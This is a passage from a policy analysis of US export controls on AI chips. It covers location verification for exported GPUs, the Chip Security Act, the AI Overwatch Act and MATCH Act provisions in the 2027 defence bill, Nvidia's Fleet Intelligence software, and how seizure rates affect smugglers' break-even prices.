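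A chip in a box cannot reply to a check, so timing replies is of little use during shipping and storage. A rule therefore has to set a date by which each chip must first reply, and treat a long period without replies as a reason for an inspection. Within weeks of the deadline, regular checks would have shown that any of Megaspeed's chips not running in its data centres were failing to reply.

**Privacy and security.** A timed reply reveals roughly where a chip is and when it is online, but nothing about the model running on it. Customers may still dislike a foreign government having that information, and military users may keep their chips off outside networks. Remote shutdown is much more dangerous, because an attacker who stole the controlling keys could disable whole data centres. A simple location check does not require a shutdown function. But Beijing has already accused Nvidia of security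 risks in the H20, and Huawei could advertise its own chips as free of American tracking.

Checking six million chips once a day would mean about 70 replies a second, which a few servers could handle. Most of the cost would come from following up on chips that stop replying. If 1% of 1.5 million exported chips stopped replying each year because they broke or their owners unplugged them, somebody would have to account for 15,000 chips annually.

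Location verification could stop a lot of large-scale smuggling because it gives early warning. The front company in the Super Micro case spent $2.5 billion over two years, or about $100 million a month. If suppliers had cut it off after two months because its chips weren't reporting their location, it would have bought only 8% as much. A reasonable guess is that location checks could stop more than half of the smuggling of new chips if somebody acts on the warnings, but no government has tried them against determined smugglers.

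A smuggler could run a seemingly legitimate data centre for a year and then ship out all its chips at once. Authorities would have only days to stop the containers, and the buyer would keep any chips that got through.

### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and physicist who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's staff in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The staff never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

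Nobody has tested tracking on a large scale against owners trying to defeat it. But the basic method needs only a signed reply and a clock, and Avellar and Grunewald say it can use security features already in the chips. They think it could be in use within about a year. The industry's objection applies better to more ambitious ideas, such as tamper-resistant hardware that measures a chip's computing. Ansari cites an estimate that this hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

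One of Nvidia's own products also weakens the objection. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across different sites. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the software, so that they can verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. It also promised to continue checking customers' sites after delivery and created the post of chief compliance officer. Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia had by then rehired as chief executive, presented the changes as support for national security.

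Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed bought and less than 2% of the chips Epoch AI expected Nvidia to make in 2026. The new requirement should increase that number, but a smuggler can avoid it by posing as a telecom company or a manufacturer instead of a cloud provider. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the customer installs the software and can switch it off. The tool is good evidence that tracking honest customers is practical, but whether it works against smugglers depends on what Nvidia does when a customer's chips stop reporting.

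### The three bills in Congress

The final House text of the annual defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on December 8, 2026. It includes all three main chip bills, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

| Bill | What the defence bill would do | Direct effect on smuggling |
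|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track their advanced chips | Potentially large, depending on how BIS applies it |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months, give Congress power over chip exports, and require licences for remote access | Little or none |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China | None |

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out that under that version the department could choose periodic inspections instead of location checks, and that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced. A smuggler with advance notice could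 set out dummy servers again.

Buyers abroad take about a quarter of American AI chips, so at the 2026 rate Nvidia would export roughly 1.5 million chips before the one-year deadline. Press reports on the December text confirm that it requires tracking but do not make clear whether the deadline changed. The March version also required mechanisms only "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves the industry room to argue for weaker ones.

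**AI Overwatch Act.** BIS already normally refuses to license Blackwell sales to China, so the Act's ban on them would mainly stop the administration from reversing that policy. The Act would also limit shipments of permitted chips to China and Macau to half of those to US customers, according to RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a Russian state news agency report that quotes the text. BIS set the same condition in January, but a future administration could not drop the statutory limit without Congress. The original version of the Act also gave Congress 30 days to review a proposed licence and block it by joint resolution, which the president could veto.

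In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), Chris McGuire says the bill would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access. The department's November rule already does this for large rentals. A law would put the rule on firmer legal ground, which Nvidia says it supports. Closing off rentals could also increase demand for smuggled chips.

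McGuire said that lawmakers had softened the MATCH Act but that it would still ban companies from using US technology to supply China with several critical tools they can now sell there. If the bill keeps Chinese chip production down, it too will make smuggled chips more valuable.

The bills were not yet law on December 9. The House was preparing to vote, possibly that week, and the Senate must also pass the defence bill and the president must sign it. Faisal notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures have a good chance. But they could still fail, as a similar measure called the GAIN AI Act did in 2025, when Nvidia lobbied with White House support to have it removed. This time the measures are in the final House text, and Nvidia says it has "confidence in Congress" to set limits on which chips go to China and how many.

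### Prices and other ways around the rules

Enforcement can reduce smuggling without catching every shipment, because the smuggler has to charge enough to cover the losses. If authorities seize a fraction s of shipments, the break-even price is:

price = cost per server ÷ (1 − s)

A smuggler with no other expenses could lose a third of all shipments and still break even at the 50% premium that Chinese buyers paid for B200 servers in 2025. Authorities would have to seize half of all shipments to raise the smuggler's break-even price to twice the American price. A developer that relied entirely on smuggled chips could then buy half as much compute as it could at the American price, which would delay it by about three months according to the capability formula. Developers with other sources would lose less time.

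Investigators found most of the known cases after the chips had reached China, so Epoch AI's 25% detection rate is not the seizure rate in this formula. A smuggler caught late loses future sales and may go to prison, but the buyer keeps the chips. Faster detection would force smugglers to replace their front companies more often. Each new company needs directors, a bank account and a believable business, and suppliers are more suspicious of new customers than they were in 2023.

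New tracking rules would not affect the 660,000 H100e already smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which will remain useful for several years. Smugglers could also buy up older, untracked chips outside China, or bring in more high-bandwidth memory for Huawei, since memory stacks cannot respond to location checks.
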